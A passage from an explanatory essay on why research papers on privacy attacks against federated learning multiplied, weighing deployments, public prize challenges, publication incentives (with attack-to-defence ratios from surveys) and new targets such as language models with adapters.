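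Health data are also a common motivation, but they were less prominent in the research itself. Only 22 of Farooq's 476 documents were in medicine, compared with 422 in computer science and 204 in engineering (a document can belong to several fields). *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* lists 46 datasets, nine of them medical, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and hospital stays. Researchers used more than 72% of the datasets only once, so most of the medical ones probably appeared in a single paper each. Later papers, such as FedLeak and FedMIA, tested medical images more thoroughly, but the growth had already begun.

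### Deployments and public programmes

Google announced its test of federated learning in its keyboard in 2017, the same year as Hitaj's attack. But the number of published attacks did not rise much until 2019, and the early attack papers rarely tried to reproduce deployed systems, such as the recurrent network in Google's keyboard.

University researchers wrote 41 of the 48 papers, company researchers wrote two, and the two groups wrote the other five together. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* suggests that academics are freer to look for ways to break a technology, while companies concentrate on making their services more secure. Google, for instance, published substantial work on defences. Deployments may therefore have made the subject seem important to academics without leading companies to publish more attacks.

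Public programmes began too late to have started the growth. The British and American governments ran prize challenges for privacy-preserving federated learning in 2022 and 2023, in which separate teams tried to attack the competitors' systems. These challenges may have encouraged some later work, but the publication counts do not include a separate figure for papers that resulted from them.

### Attacks, defences and the rewards for publishing

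New attacks lead to research on defences, and new defences lead to research on attacks. Defences that alter gradients prompted Li's 2022 attack, secure aggregation prompted LOKI, and doubts about earlier attacks prompted FedLeak.

New attacks and defences can keep a field growing by prompting work in response, but in the early years most researchers were still showing that an attack was possible. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* reviewed 48 papers, of which 37 proposed a new method and 11 evaluated existing ones. Only 16 tested attacks against noise, compression or similar changes to the updates, and three considered cryptographic defences.

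Zhang argues that attack papers are also easier to publish. An attack can count as new if it works on one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the model much worse. A published defence can also lose its value when someone breaks it. For four surveys of federated learning, Zhang's counts are consistent with this argument:

| Survey | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
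|---|---|---|---|
| Carletti and colleagues | 50 | 28 | 1.8 |
| Du and colleagues | 40 | 14 | 2.9 |
| Bai and colleagues | 24 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 23 | 13 | 1.8 |

The ratios are weaker evidence about rewards than they seem. Carletti and Du were surveying attacks, so they had more reason to look for attacks than for defences. Zhang found that surveys of a particular defence, such as differentially private models, cite mostly defences. Companies may also keep their defences secret, which would make defences look scarcer than they are.

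Comparing publication venues is a better test of whether reviewers favour attacks, because the venues choose from the same papers under different rules. In Zhang's data on AI security as a whole, security venues had published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers (2.1 to 1), while AI research venues had published 332 and 297 (1.1 to 1). This fits the argument that security reviewers favour attacks, although researchers may also submit attack papers to security conferences more often. Zhang did not separate federated learning in this comparison.

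Even a strong preference for attacks would explain growth only if it became stronger or the number of researchers rose. Zhang's yearly series suggests that their number rose across AI security. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. Attacks on federated learning therefore increased while other attacks on AI systems were increasing. A full test would need to compare them with membership inference on centrally trained models.

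Not every paper in the count describes a greater threat, because some, like Du's survey, cast doubt on earlier attacks.

### New targets

New kinds of model give researchers a reason to repeat old attacks. Attacks on text multiplied from 2022, and attacks on large models with small adapters followed from 2025. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the same expansion, from single records to large batches, several training rounds and language models. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended the attack to systems that learn from rewards for their actions.

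New targets did not cause the first increase, because most researchers attacked image classifiers until 2021. Targets changed even more slowly in membership inference, where 21 of the 24 attacks that Bai and colleagues list are against classifiers. The other three are an attack on a model that predicts brain age, an attack on a recommendation system, and Melis's word-list attack.

New targets better explain the research published since 2024. Of the eleven attacks known from 2026, five, including MineGrad and ProjRes, target large pretrained models that clients adapt. This small, nonrandom sample cannot show how common such attacks are, but it does show that language models and adapters have become a major subject and that researchers now have many targets besides image classifiers. Nobody has yet published the yearly counts for 2025 and 2026 that would show whether these targets increased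 the total number of papers or only changed what the papers are about.
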